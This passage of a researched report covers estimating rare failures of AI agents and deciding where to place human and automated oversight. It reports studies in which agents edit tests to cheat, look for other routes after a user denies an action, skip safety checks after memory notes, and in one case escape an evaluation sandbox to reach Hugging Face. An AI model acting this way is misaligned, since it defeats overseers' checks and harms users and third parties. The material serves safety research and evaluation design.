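estimate = (1/N) × Σ w, where w = original probability / altered probability

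Suppose an altered migration agent deletes the customer's orders in half of its runs, and each of those runs is 5,000 times as likely as it was with the original agent. Each one counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 48 of 100 altered runs delete the orders, the estimated failure rate for the original agent is 48 × (1/5,000) / 100, or 0.96 in 10,000. The true rate is 1 in 10,000. Estimating it from 100 altered runs is about as precise as estimating it from a million ordinary ones.

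### When the altered agent misses a way to fail

The saving is this large only if the alteration makes every way of failing more likely by a similar factor. It would be smaller if, for example, the agent could lose the orders in two ways and the alteration made only one of them more likely.

| How the orders are lost | Original agent | Altered agent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the old copy | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.00002 |
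| Agent overwrites the old copy | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |

The true risk is still 1 in 10,000, and the estimates are correct on average, but almost none of them is close. In 1,000 altered runs, the tester will see about 500 deletions and, 99% of the time, no overwriting. The estimate is then 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. The other 1% of the time, one case of overwriting with a weight of 9 raises the estimate to about 0.9%, which is 90 times too high.

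Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two sources of error. If r is the share of altered runs that fail, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first term is large when failures are still scarce. In the second, D measures how differently the original and altered agents divide their failures among the possible ways of failing, and is zero if the proportions match. In the example, the first term in the brackets is 1 and the second is about 81,000. Reducing the standard error to 10% would take 8.1 million runs of the altered agent, eight times as many as with the original agent.

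A tester can't detect this from the batch itself, and 500 failures with identical weights would make the estimate look very precise. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, noting that stable weights among the observed failures can't show that the altered model has covered the others.

### Splitting a run into stages

Splitting treats a tiny probability as a product of moderate ones. A one-in-100,000 failure might lie at the end of five stages, each of which one run in ten passes after reaching the stage before. For the migration, the stages could be:

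1. the disk is nearly full;
2. the agent starts deleting files to make room;
3. it deletes something outside its own working folder;
4. the backup turns out to be off;
5. the agent deletes the orders.

The tester runs 1,000 migrations and saves the complete state of the roughly 100 that reach the first stage. The tester then starts 1,000 continuations from those saved states, saves the states of those that reach the second stage, and so on. After 5,000 partial runs, the final estimate would have a standard error of about 21% if the continuations were independent, but the real error would be larger because many continuations start from the same few states. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million full runs to reach a 21% standard error.

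For a one-in-100,000 failure, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, put the cost at about 100,000 samples with splitting and ten million without.

Splitting resembles the milestone tests for dangerous capabilities, but its later stages start from states that real runs have reached, not ones that testers have prepared. The pass rates of the stages can therefore be safely multiplied even when success at each stage has a shared cause. With the leaked password that lets a run pass every milestone, 8.8% of runs pass the first stage and all of their continuations pass the rest, so the product is the correct 8.8%.

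The product includes only failures that pass through the chosen stages. If an agent mistook the live database for the test copy while there was plenty of disk space left, that failure would need a separate estimate. Choosing good stages is also hard. The ideal measure of progress at any moment would be the chance that the run will end in the failure, but as Yang and colleagues point out, that chance at the start of the run is the very probability being estimated.

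### From single tokens to full replies

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), named the problem *low probability estimation* in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They fed different types of random text to three tiny language models and estimated how often a given token (a word or part of one) would be the model's top choice to come next. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. To check the estimates, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of text and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest of these tokens, the check relies on only about four occurrences.

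Their two importance-sampling methods changed the input text instead of the model, favouring words that made the target token more likely. They compared these with extrapolation from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The better version splits each set of activations into two parts, assumes the parts vary independently, and recombines them across samples. This turns 65,536 samples into over four billion artificial ones.

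Importance sampling was more accurate, but it has to find at least one failure. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate a probability of zero. Treating the codes as random could give the right probability at once. A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), tries to combine the two approaches by searching for rare events among the activations.

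A developer could easily block a single dangerous token with a filter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested full replies instead. It put 313 harmful requests to five open models, with no tricks to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

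To avoid sampling so many answers, they made an unsafe version of each model by *activation steering*. They computed the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added a multiple of it to the activations as the model wrote. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they can blend the unsafe version with the original at every token, or use the unsafe version for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. The tokens that the original writes don't affect the weight, because the probability of sampling them is the same as in the original model.

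This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the check used 10,000 answers per request, so at that probability it rests on about one harmful answer, which is too few to estimate the true rate reliably.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one request is little help in predicting the risk across a whole deployment. They extrapolated from their estimates for many requests to unseen ones, as Jones and colleagues had done from the highest risk scores. This approach would be more practical if each estimate took less compute.

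*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which makes a long series of small changes to a text and uses a score to steer them towards the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tested it with a limited computing budget, it gave accurate estimates for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

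Pernice and Aranguri claim a larger reduction in rollouts in a 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They started with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse. At each step, they blended the two models' scores for every possible next token. They measured how often various blends complied with a harmful request, then extended the trend to estimate how often the original model would comply.

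The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model increased. If a blend with 50% of the original complies 10% of the time and one with 70% complies 1% of the time, extending the line to 100% gives about 0.03% for the original. The researchers found this pattern by experiment and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

They measured the 30-fold saving on requests that the model refused 100 times in a row, by testing how well each method identified which ones the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. This is a different task from estimating a rate, because a method can rank requests well even if all its estimated rates are ten times too high. They also report beating importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew every answer from the copy that doesn't refuse, without the blending and switching that Angell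 and colleagues used to control the weights.

### Learned stages and assumed rates

In June 2026, Wang, Dong and colleagues applied splitting without asking an expert to define the stages. Their method, SCARCE, uses a neural network to turn each input or reply into a list of numbers and scores how close that list is to the lists for known failures. It sets each stage so that about a tenth of the samples pass.

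The first test of SCARCE used distorted images of handwritten digits, which a classifier misread about 0.4% of the time. Conventional splitting gave an estimate more than twice the true rate, and SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller. But ordinary sampling can easily measure a rate of 0.4%.

The test on language models covers rarer events, but their rates were calculated rather than observed. One model tried to talk another into giving harmful answers and succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, depending on the turn of the dialogue. The researchers then assumed that, for example, one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and divided the success rate by 1,000. SCARCE's estimates differed from the resulting rates by 2.6% on average, although those rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%.

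SCARCE also needs labelled failures to correct its estimates. When the researchers switched to another style of attack, the error was about 42%. Recalibrating the method with examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%. A vendor whose agent has never lost a customer's data has no real examples of that failure to calibrate with.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a related method that measures progress from the model's activations. In ordinary sampling, one event occurred about nine times in 100,000. Two versions of the method gave estimates that were 13% and 30% too low.

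### Training a model to fail

Yang and colleagues' method, published in September 2026, trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event. Each training step makes the event more likely and penalises the copy for departing from the original's probabilities. The penalty grows when the weights become too uneven. Unlike activation steering, the training needs no examples of the failure, only a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely.

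For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest using the delete command as the signal. This would also encourage delete attempts that fail for lack of permission, but those would only waste runs, because the tester gives them a weight of zero. A signal that ignored some ways of losing data would be more harmful, since it could recreate the problem of the overwritten copy.

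Their main experiments were much simpler. GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 continued the words "Once upon a time", and the event was a particular token appearing within the next 10 to 50 tokens. This let the researchers check probabilities as low as one in a billion, which would have taken around 100 billion runs by counting occurrences. At each point in an ordinary run, they could read the chance that the token would come next, even though it almost never did. Adding up those chances in each run, stopping if the token appeared, and averaging the totals over many runs gives the event's true probability.

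For 50-token outputs and probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method needed about 1,100 runs to get within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. It reduced computation by less, about 950-fold, because the researchers had to train a separate copy of the model for each event.

The saving in computation shrank quickly as events became more complicated. At best, it was 35-fold for three given words in a fixed order and 11-fold when the words could come in any order. In the any-order case, training for the more common combinations used more computation than it saved. The larger model also needed about four times as many runs as the smaller one. The ways an AI system could lose a customer's orders are presumably harder to cover than three words in any order.

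### A test of the missing failures

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, from October 2026, gives the clearest evidence of what happens when an altered model misses some ways of failing. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure code. To make insecure code common again, they reversed the training's effect on the model's token probabilities, then shifted the probabilities further in that reverse direction. They made two estimates from the same batch of 1,024 outputs.

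One estimate reweights the failures in the usual way. The other extends a straight line back to the trained model, much as Pernice and Aranguri do, but needs only one batch to find the slope. Each failure's token probabilities show how quickly that output becomes less likely as the alteration weakens, and averaging this rate over the failures gives the slope for the overall failure rate.

Of the 41 estimates the researchers made with the line, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. The rarest rates were a few in 100,000. Reweighting did well on one-line pieces of code that could fail in only one way. The table shows some of the results for longer functions, which could fail in several ways. Its second column gives the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared in the altered model's batch.

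| Direct count | Failures covered | Reweighting | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 77 times too low | 1.3 times too high |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0% | 11 times too high | 1.2 times too low |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 24 times too low | 8 times too low |
| 9 in 100,000 | 94% | 1.3 times too low | 1.9 times too high |
| 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 1.3 times too high | 5 times too high |

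The first two rows show both errors from the migration example. In the first, the batch missed the failures that mattered, and in the second, a rare failure appeared once and dominated the estimate. The 95% interval around the first row's reweighted estimate ran from only 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, so it didn't show how far off the estimate was. The covered share would have revealed the problem, but a tester can calculate it only after counting failures directly, which the method is meant to avoid.

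A large disagreement between the two estimates is at least a warning sign. Comparing them isn't a complete check, because both can be wrong in the same direction, as in the third row.

### What the methods have been tested on

None of these methods has been tested on an agent that uses tools over many steps.

| Method | Output tested | Rarest probability checked | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
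| Wu and Hilton | One token | 1 in a billion | No single figure |
| Angell and colleagues | One reply | 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Pernice and Aranguri | One reply | 1 in 100,000 | Up to 30 times fewer, for ranking requests |
| SCARCE | Image labels, and replies within attack dialogues | About 0.4%, on images | About 100-fold at 1 in 100,000, in theory |
| Yang and colleagues | Up to 50 tokens | 1 in a billion, from token probabilities | Over 800-fold in computation, for the rarest single tokens |
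| ALE | Short pieces of code | A few in 100,000 | About 1,000 labelled outputs instead of hundreds of thousands |

SCARCE comes closest to a multi-step test, but it scored each turn of a conversation separately, and the model had no tools. Pernice and Aranguri expect their method to work for any pass-or-fail test, including one with several turns, but they tried it only on single replies. Yang and colleagues say agents motivated their work. ARC had already called in 2024 for tests on long outputs and on models that act in the world.

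### Thousands of actions

Importance sampling gets harder as runs get longer, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its actions. Suppose the ratio for each action typically varies by 5%, independently of the others. The logarithm of the weight then has a variance of 0.05² times the number of actions. If that logarithm follows a bell curve, N failing runs give an estimate only about as precise as N × e^(−variance) equally weighted ones would.

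| Actions per run | Variance of the log weight | What 1,000 failing runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 780 |
| 500 | 1.25 | 290 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 7 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 1, because a single run dominates |

The growth isn't always this fast. Yang and colleagues needed about 350 runs for ten-token outputs and 1,100 for 50-token outputs, so their training kept the weights fairly even. But an agent may write hundreds of tokens for one action, and the migration has 2,000 actions.

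The tester could preserve more precision by altering the agent only at its 16 or so irreversible actions. With the same 5% variation, 1,000 failing runs would then be worth about 960 equally weighted ones. But this wouldn't make earlier mistakes more common. If most losses begin when the agent switches off a backup, the altered agent would still do that as rarely as the original.

Splitting avoids the problem because the original agent takes every action and there are no weights to multiply. But the tester must save and copy the whole environment at each stage, including the database and anything the agent has started elsewhere. This is feasible if everything runs inside a virtual machine, but not if the agent's actions have had effects outside it, such as an email that a customer has already read.

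Either method would normally need simulated tools. The simulation does not directly affect the weights, because a tool's response to a given command is equally likely whichever agent sent the command, and so cancels out of the ratio. But the result is the failure rate in the simulation, which may differ from the rate with real tools. An altered agent will also send unusual commands more often, and records of past runs contain the least information about how tools respond to those.

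ALE needs fewer labels because it first generates a few thousand unlabelled outputs. These are cheap when each is a line of code, but at $20 a run, 3,000 unlabelled migrations would cost $60,000. Importance sampling requires the original model's token probabilities, including those for its hidden reasoning, so a vendor that rents a model from another company usually couldn't use it.

### Changing the conditions instead of the agent

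A vendor without access to the model can make failures more common by changing the task. Suppose the disk was nearly full in one out of every 200 of the vendor's logged migrations. The vendor runs 1,000 test migrations with a nearly full disk, and the agent loses the orders in 20 of them. The risk of losing orders because of a nearly full disk is then 2% × 1/200, or one in 10,000 migrations. In 1,000 ordinary migrations, the vendor would expect 0.1 such losses and probably see none.

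This is also importance sampling, but each run has a single weight, however many actions it contains. It seems the most practical version for long tasks, provided the vendor knows which conditions matter and how common they are. The frequency is often unknown, as it was for condensed histories that omit the limits on an agent's authority. If a vendor found that its own condensed histories omitted those limits in one run out of 1,000, it could use that rate to turn a test of its agent under that condition into a forecast.

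The result leaves out losses that occur under other conditions. The vendor would have to test those conditions separately, and if it saw no failures, it could only put an upper limit on that part of the risk.

### The danger of provoking failures

Making severe failures common also makes an accident during testing more likely. Suppose the original agent tries to break out of its sandbox once in 10,000 runs, and one in 1,000 attempts succeeds. A test of 10,000 runs would have a 0.1% chance of an escape. If the altered agent tries in half of its runs, the same test would produce about five escapes. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an evaluation that was supposed to isolate them, even though nobody had altered them to make escapes more likely.

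The altered model is a risk if someone steals it or connects it to real tools by mistake. The ALE researchers argue that anyone able to run their method already has the less safe model. That argument applies less to Yang and colleagues' approach, which creates a new model trained to produce the failure. For a failure such as attacking another company's systems, a tester would need a far more secure sandbox than the original agent requires.

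## What does expected harm imply for oversight?

An engineer who has estimated how likely an agent is to fail still has to decide which of its actions a person should check. She can't read all 2,000 actions in a migration, and checking the wrong ones costs money without making the customer's orders safer.

### When an action is worth checking

Let p be the chance that an action causes a failure, D the damage, q the chance that a check catches the problem in time, and c the cost of the check. The action's expected harm is p × D, and a check removes a share q of it. The check is therefore worth its cost when

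p × D × q > c

Suppose the probability of failure, p, is one in a million, a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions, and each check takes $2 of the reviewer's time. If the failure would cost $10 million, the check prevents $9 of expected harm and is worthwhile. If it would cost $10,000, the check prevents less than one cent of expected harm and isn't worthwhile, even though the failure is just as likely. The check breaks even when the failure would cost about $2.2 million.

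A severe failure can contribute far more expected harm than a milder, more likely one. In the migration, a $1,000 nuisance is 25 times as likely as the loss of $5 million worth of records, but checking an average action prevents about two cents of expected harm from nuisances and $4.50 from lost records.

Reversibility limits the damage from a failure. If an engineer can restore a deleted table in an hour, D is the cost of that hour, however valuable the table is. In the migration, checking all 2,000 actions would cost $4,000 and prevent about $9,000 of expected harm from lost records. If all of that risk lies in the 16 or so irreversible actions, checking only those would prevent the same harm for about $32.

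Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar way of sorting actions. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check, since version control makes the edits easy to review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Cursor, a competing coding tool, also uses its automated reviewer only for actions that its fixed rules and sandbox don't cover.

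The damage an action can do may change during a task. Deleting the old copy of the orders costs little while the backup is running, but $5 million after the agent has switched the backup off. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A reviewer who sees only the delete command can't tell whether the backup is running. This is one reason OpenAI's monitor for long runs follows the whole run.

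### How far apart to place review points

Some damage grows until somebody notices it. Suppose an agent maintains a company's website for weeks, and a mistake in its pricing code would cost the company $10,000 an hour. An engineer has to decide how often to review the agent's work.

Let D now stand for the damage per hour, λ for the hazard rate of such a mistake, and c for the cost of a review. Reviewing every T hours costs c/T per hour. A mistake is about equally likely to happen at any point between two reviews, so it lasts T/2 hours on average before the next one. The total cost per hour is therefore

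c/T + λDT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when its derivative, −c/T² + λD/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(λD))

With a $20 review, a hazard rate of 0.001 per hour and damage of $10,000 per hour, T is √(40/10), or two hours.

| Time between reviews | Reviews, per hour | Expected damage, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $40 | $2.50 | $42.50 |
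| 1 hour | $20 | $5 | $25 |
| 2 hours | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| 4 hours | $5 | $20 | $25 |
| 8 hours | $2.50 | $40 | $42.50 |

The engineer doesn't need a precise hazard rate. If her estimate is wrong by a factor of four, her interval is wrong by a factor of two and the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. An error of a factor of 100 raises the cost to about five times the minimum.

The formula also assumes that a review always finds the mistake. If each review has only a 50% chance of finding it, the mistake lasts one and a half intervals on average. The best interval then falls to about 70 minutes, and the total cost rises to about $35 an hour. The cost would rise further if a reviewer who missed the mistake once were likely to miss it again.

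*A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) derived the same square root for programs that save their work in case of a crash. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a crash. The best interval between saves is about √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). For an IBM computer that failed about every 15 hours and took 15 seconds to save, Young calculated an interval of 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the formula for fifty years.

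Young assumed that operators notice a failure almost at once, so they lose only the work done since the last save. If a pricing mistake causes no crash, the damage continues until the next review. The formulas match because the average loss in both problems is proportional to half the interval.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) places review points according to each step's chance of success and the time it takes to confirm a result, find an error and redo the work, instead of spacing them evenly. In a test, 48 people supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took about 14% less time with these intermediate checks than with a check only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. But the model assumes the agent can always redo a step, so a mistake only adds time.

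### Harm that no review can undo

Periodic reviews can't undo an email that a customer has already read. If a failure does all its damage at once, the expected harm per hour is the hazard rate times that damage, and doesn't depend on T, the time between reviews. More frequent reviews would only add work, unless they caught an earlier mistake that made the failure possible.

To prevent this kind of harm, either a person or a separate system must approve the action beforehand, or the agent must not have permission to take it. Removing the permission is better when the task doesn't need it. For example, a migration agent doesn't need to delete backups, so removing that permission barely affects its work and protects the backups without relying on an attentive reviewer.

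A permission rule prevents a harm only if it covers every route to that harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that when a user denies a request, agents look for another way to do the task. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to delete a backup might still be able to overwrite it.

Sometimes the system can delay the damage instead. If a database keeps deleted records for 24 hours before erasing them, the engineer can still recover the orders in the morning. The reviews then have to be frequent enough to leave her time to recover records before they are erased.

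### When reviewers approve by habit

A 90% catch rate may be far too optimistic for a person who approves commands all day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In a more direct test, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

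If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 million loss, a $2 check with a 13.6% catch rate prevents $1.36 of expected harm, which is less than the check costs. At the same odds, a one-cent automated check with an 89% catch rate would be worthwhile for any loss above about $11,000.

Anthropic sells the product it tested. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code, but the fall in attention over a session is still hard to dismiss.

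The testers also added little to the automated check. They rejected 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% (six of 116) of those it missed. Like two copies of a model, the testers and the check tended to miss the same problems.

The automated check does worse on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include the migration.

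One response to reviewer fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer starts to approve everything. Anthropic's figures suggest how large the effect could be. If the engineer saw only the 16 irreversible actions and caught 17% of the dangerous ones, she would prevent $1,700 of expected harm for $32. If she saw all 2,000 actions and caught 5% of the dangerous ones, she would prevent $500 for $4,000.

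Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action.

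The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but people who used them blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 when asked. Fatigue is probably not the main explanation, because there were so few prompts.

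Reviewers also need to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the approval prompt whether the user could undo the action.

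People may pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Some of those rejections surely reflect preferences rather than danger, but a plan gives the reviewer a chance to ask, for example, why a migration needs to touch the backup. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the ways agent platforms are moving beyond simple approval.

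A vendor can also measure its reviewers' catch rate instead of guessing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted deletions, q is roughly 60% for errors of that kind. The paper also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the work is approved.

### Other ways to reduce expected harm

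Checking is only one way to reduce expected harm. Other measures work on different parts of the calculation.

| Measure | What it reduces | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter tasks | The number of actions in each task | The risk per action |
| Attempt limits | The time a stuck agent has to do harm | The risk on each attempt |
| Narrower permissions | The chance that a forbidden attempt succeeds | Harm from permitted actions |
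| Backups | The damage from lost data | The chance of a loss, and damage from leaks |
| An option to stop and ask | The pressure to break a rule when a task is blocked | Harm from an agent that sees no problem |

Backups can reduce expected harm the most for their cost. If a separate backup would cut the cost of losing records from $5 million to $50,000, the expected harm from that loss would fall from $10,000 to $100 per migration, even if the agent behaved no differently. But the agent must not be able to switch that backup off.

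When measures change different parts of the calculation, their effects multiply. If narrower permissions also halved the chance of a loss, the expected harm would fall to $50.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested three measures on the same kind of task: attempt limits, narrower permissions and an option to stop. The tasks were existing coding problems altered to be impossible, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. Such cheating exceeds the agent's authority, so it counts as a harmful action, though a mild one.

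On tasks based on real software repairs, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised success on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, so a strict attempt limit means fewer of those tasks get solved. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but made agents worse at the solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

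Telling agents that they could end a run by flagging it for a person had the largest effect on some models. In the version that added contradictory tests, the cheating rate fell from 49% to 12% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and from 54% to 9% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on solvable tasks fell only slightly.

Instructions alone can also greatly reduce cheating. On a simpler set of problems, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) found a similar limit in cybersecurity challenges, where 21 of 22 models cheated under ordinary instructions and eight still cheated under the strictest.

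In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) separated the effect of instructions from that of a reporting tool. Eight newer models worked on nine solvable coding problems with faulty tests.

| What the agents had | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A tool for reporting a problem | 15.0% |
| A written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
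| Both | 5.3% |

With both measures in place, six of the eight models never cheated, and Gomez found no detectable loss in how many problems they solved. The two exceptions were Google's Gemini models. One of them cheated more with either measure alone than with no measures at all. Nine problems are too few to show how well the results would carry over to other work. The prompts also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the tool's effect isn't entirely separate from the effect of those instructions.

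The agents mentioned a fault in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of all runs, but reported one in their submitted answers in only 12%. Developers seem to need to make reporting an explicit option and encourage agents to use it.

An agent's memory can undermine this option. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent could save a note for later sessions. The researchers then gave it simulated high-stakes tasks where it should have asked the user or run a check.

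Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With them, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The researchers designed these tasks to expose the problem, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. But the results show how a tired user could disable a safeguard for important tasks by dismissing a prompt about a trivial one.

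Liang and colleagues also ran ImpossibleBench on newer models. Four Claude models cheated on 28% to 30% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5 on 18%. When agents had notes from earlier sessions in which they had rightly updated outdated tests, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's barely changed. A low rate in a fresh session may therefore not hold for an agent that carries notes from one task to the next.

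### What oversight costs

Oversight also slows down useful work. If the migration agent stops at 1 a.m. to ask a question while the engineer is asleep, the work waits until morning. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although these teams may have been more productive to begin with. The cost c in the rule should include such delays as well as the reviewer's time.

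False alarms add to the burden of oversight. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, it would block eight ordinary actions in a migration of 2,000 if it checked them all. A block usually causes little disruption because the agent can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system hands control to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

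Oversight can make more tasks worth delegating. Suppose the migration agent saves the company $3,000 in labour but, without checks, has an expected harm of $10,050. The company should not use it. If checking the 16 irreversible actions prevents 90% of the expected loss of records, the remaining harm and the checks together cost $1,082, which is less than the $3,000 saved, so delegating the migration becomes worthwhile.

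This calculation works only if D includes harm to everyone affected. A company that counts only its own losses will check too little when its agent can damage someone else's systems. For example, Hugging Face had no say in how closely OpenAI supervised the agents that attacked it.

### When splitting a task helps

At a constant hazard rate, dividing a job into eight parts doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. It can even hide a problem if different reviewers approve two permitted steps that together leak customer records.

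Splitting a task helps when a failure needs two mistakes and someone can correct the first before the second happens. Suppose the company loses its orders only if the agent switches off the backup and later deletes the old copy, and each mistake is rare and equally likely at any point. If an engineer makes sure the backup is on after each of the eight parts, a loss requires both mistakes to happen within the same part, which is about one-eighth as likely. At $20 a review, the seven reviews between the parts cost $140.

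The engineer would get the same benefit by pausing one long run at those seven points. Without the reviews, the backup would stay off from one part to the next, and splitting the job would make no difference. The chance of this two-step failure grows with the square of the time between reviews, so a stretch twice as long is about four times as risky.

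## How far can the estimates be trusted when the stakes are extreme?

In the oversight calculations, we assumed we knew the chance that an agent loses the customer's orders and the cost if it does. For a $5 million loss, rough numbers are often good enough. Checking the 16 irreversible actions at $2 each would still be worth the money if the true risk were 280 times lower than the estimate. Much larger losses are harder to plan for because the tolerable probability becomes so small that a mistake in the analysis is far more likely than the event itself, and there may be no data on how large the damage can get.

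### Errors in the analysis

Suppose an analyst concludes from simulations and importance sampling that an agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure holds only if the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The analyst has estimated only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk is one in 1,000 in that case. The second term is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total is about the same, which is 10,000 times the analyst's figure.

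| Stated risk | Total risk | Share due to a possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 101 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,200 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% |

The correction barely changes an ordinary estimate, such as the migration's 0.2%, but it makes up most of the total when the estimated risk is very small. If an engineer improved the agent enough to cut its estimated risk from one in a million to one in a billion, the total would fall by only 9%, while halving the chance of a mistake in the analysis would lower it by almost half.

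A 1% chance that an estimate rests on a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers never get retracted. The same researchers look for mistakes in the background theory, the model built from it, and the calculations. For an agent, the theory might wrongly assume that copies fail independently. The model might leave out one way the agent could lose the orders, such as overwriting them. A calculation error can be as small as a wrong sign, like the one in the published formula for forecasting the riskiest inputs.

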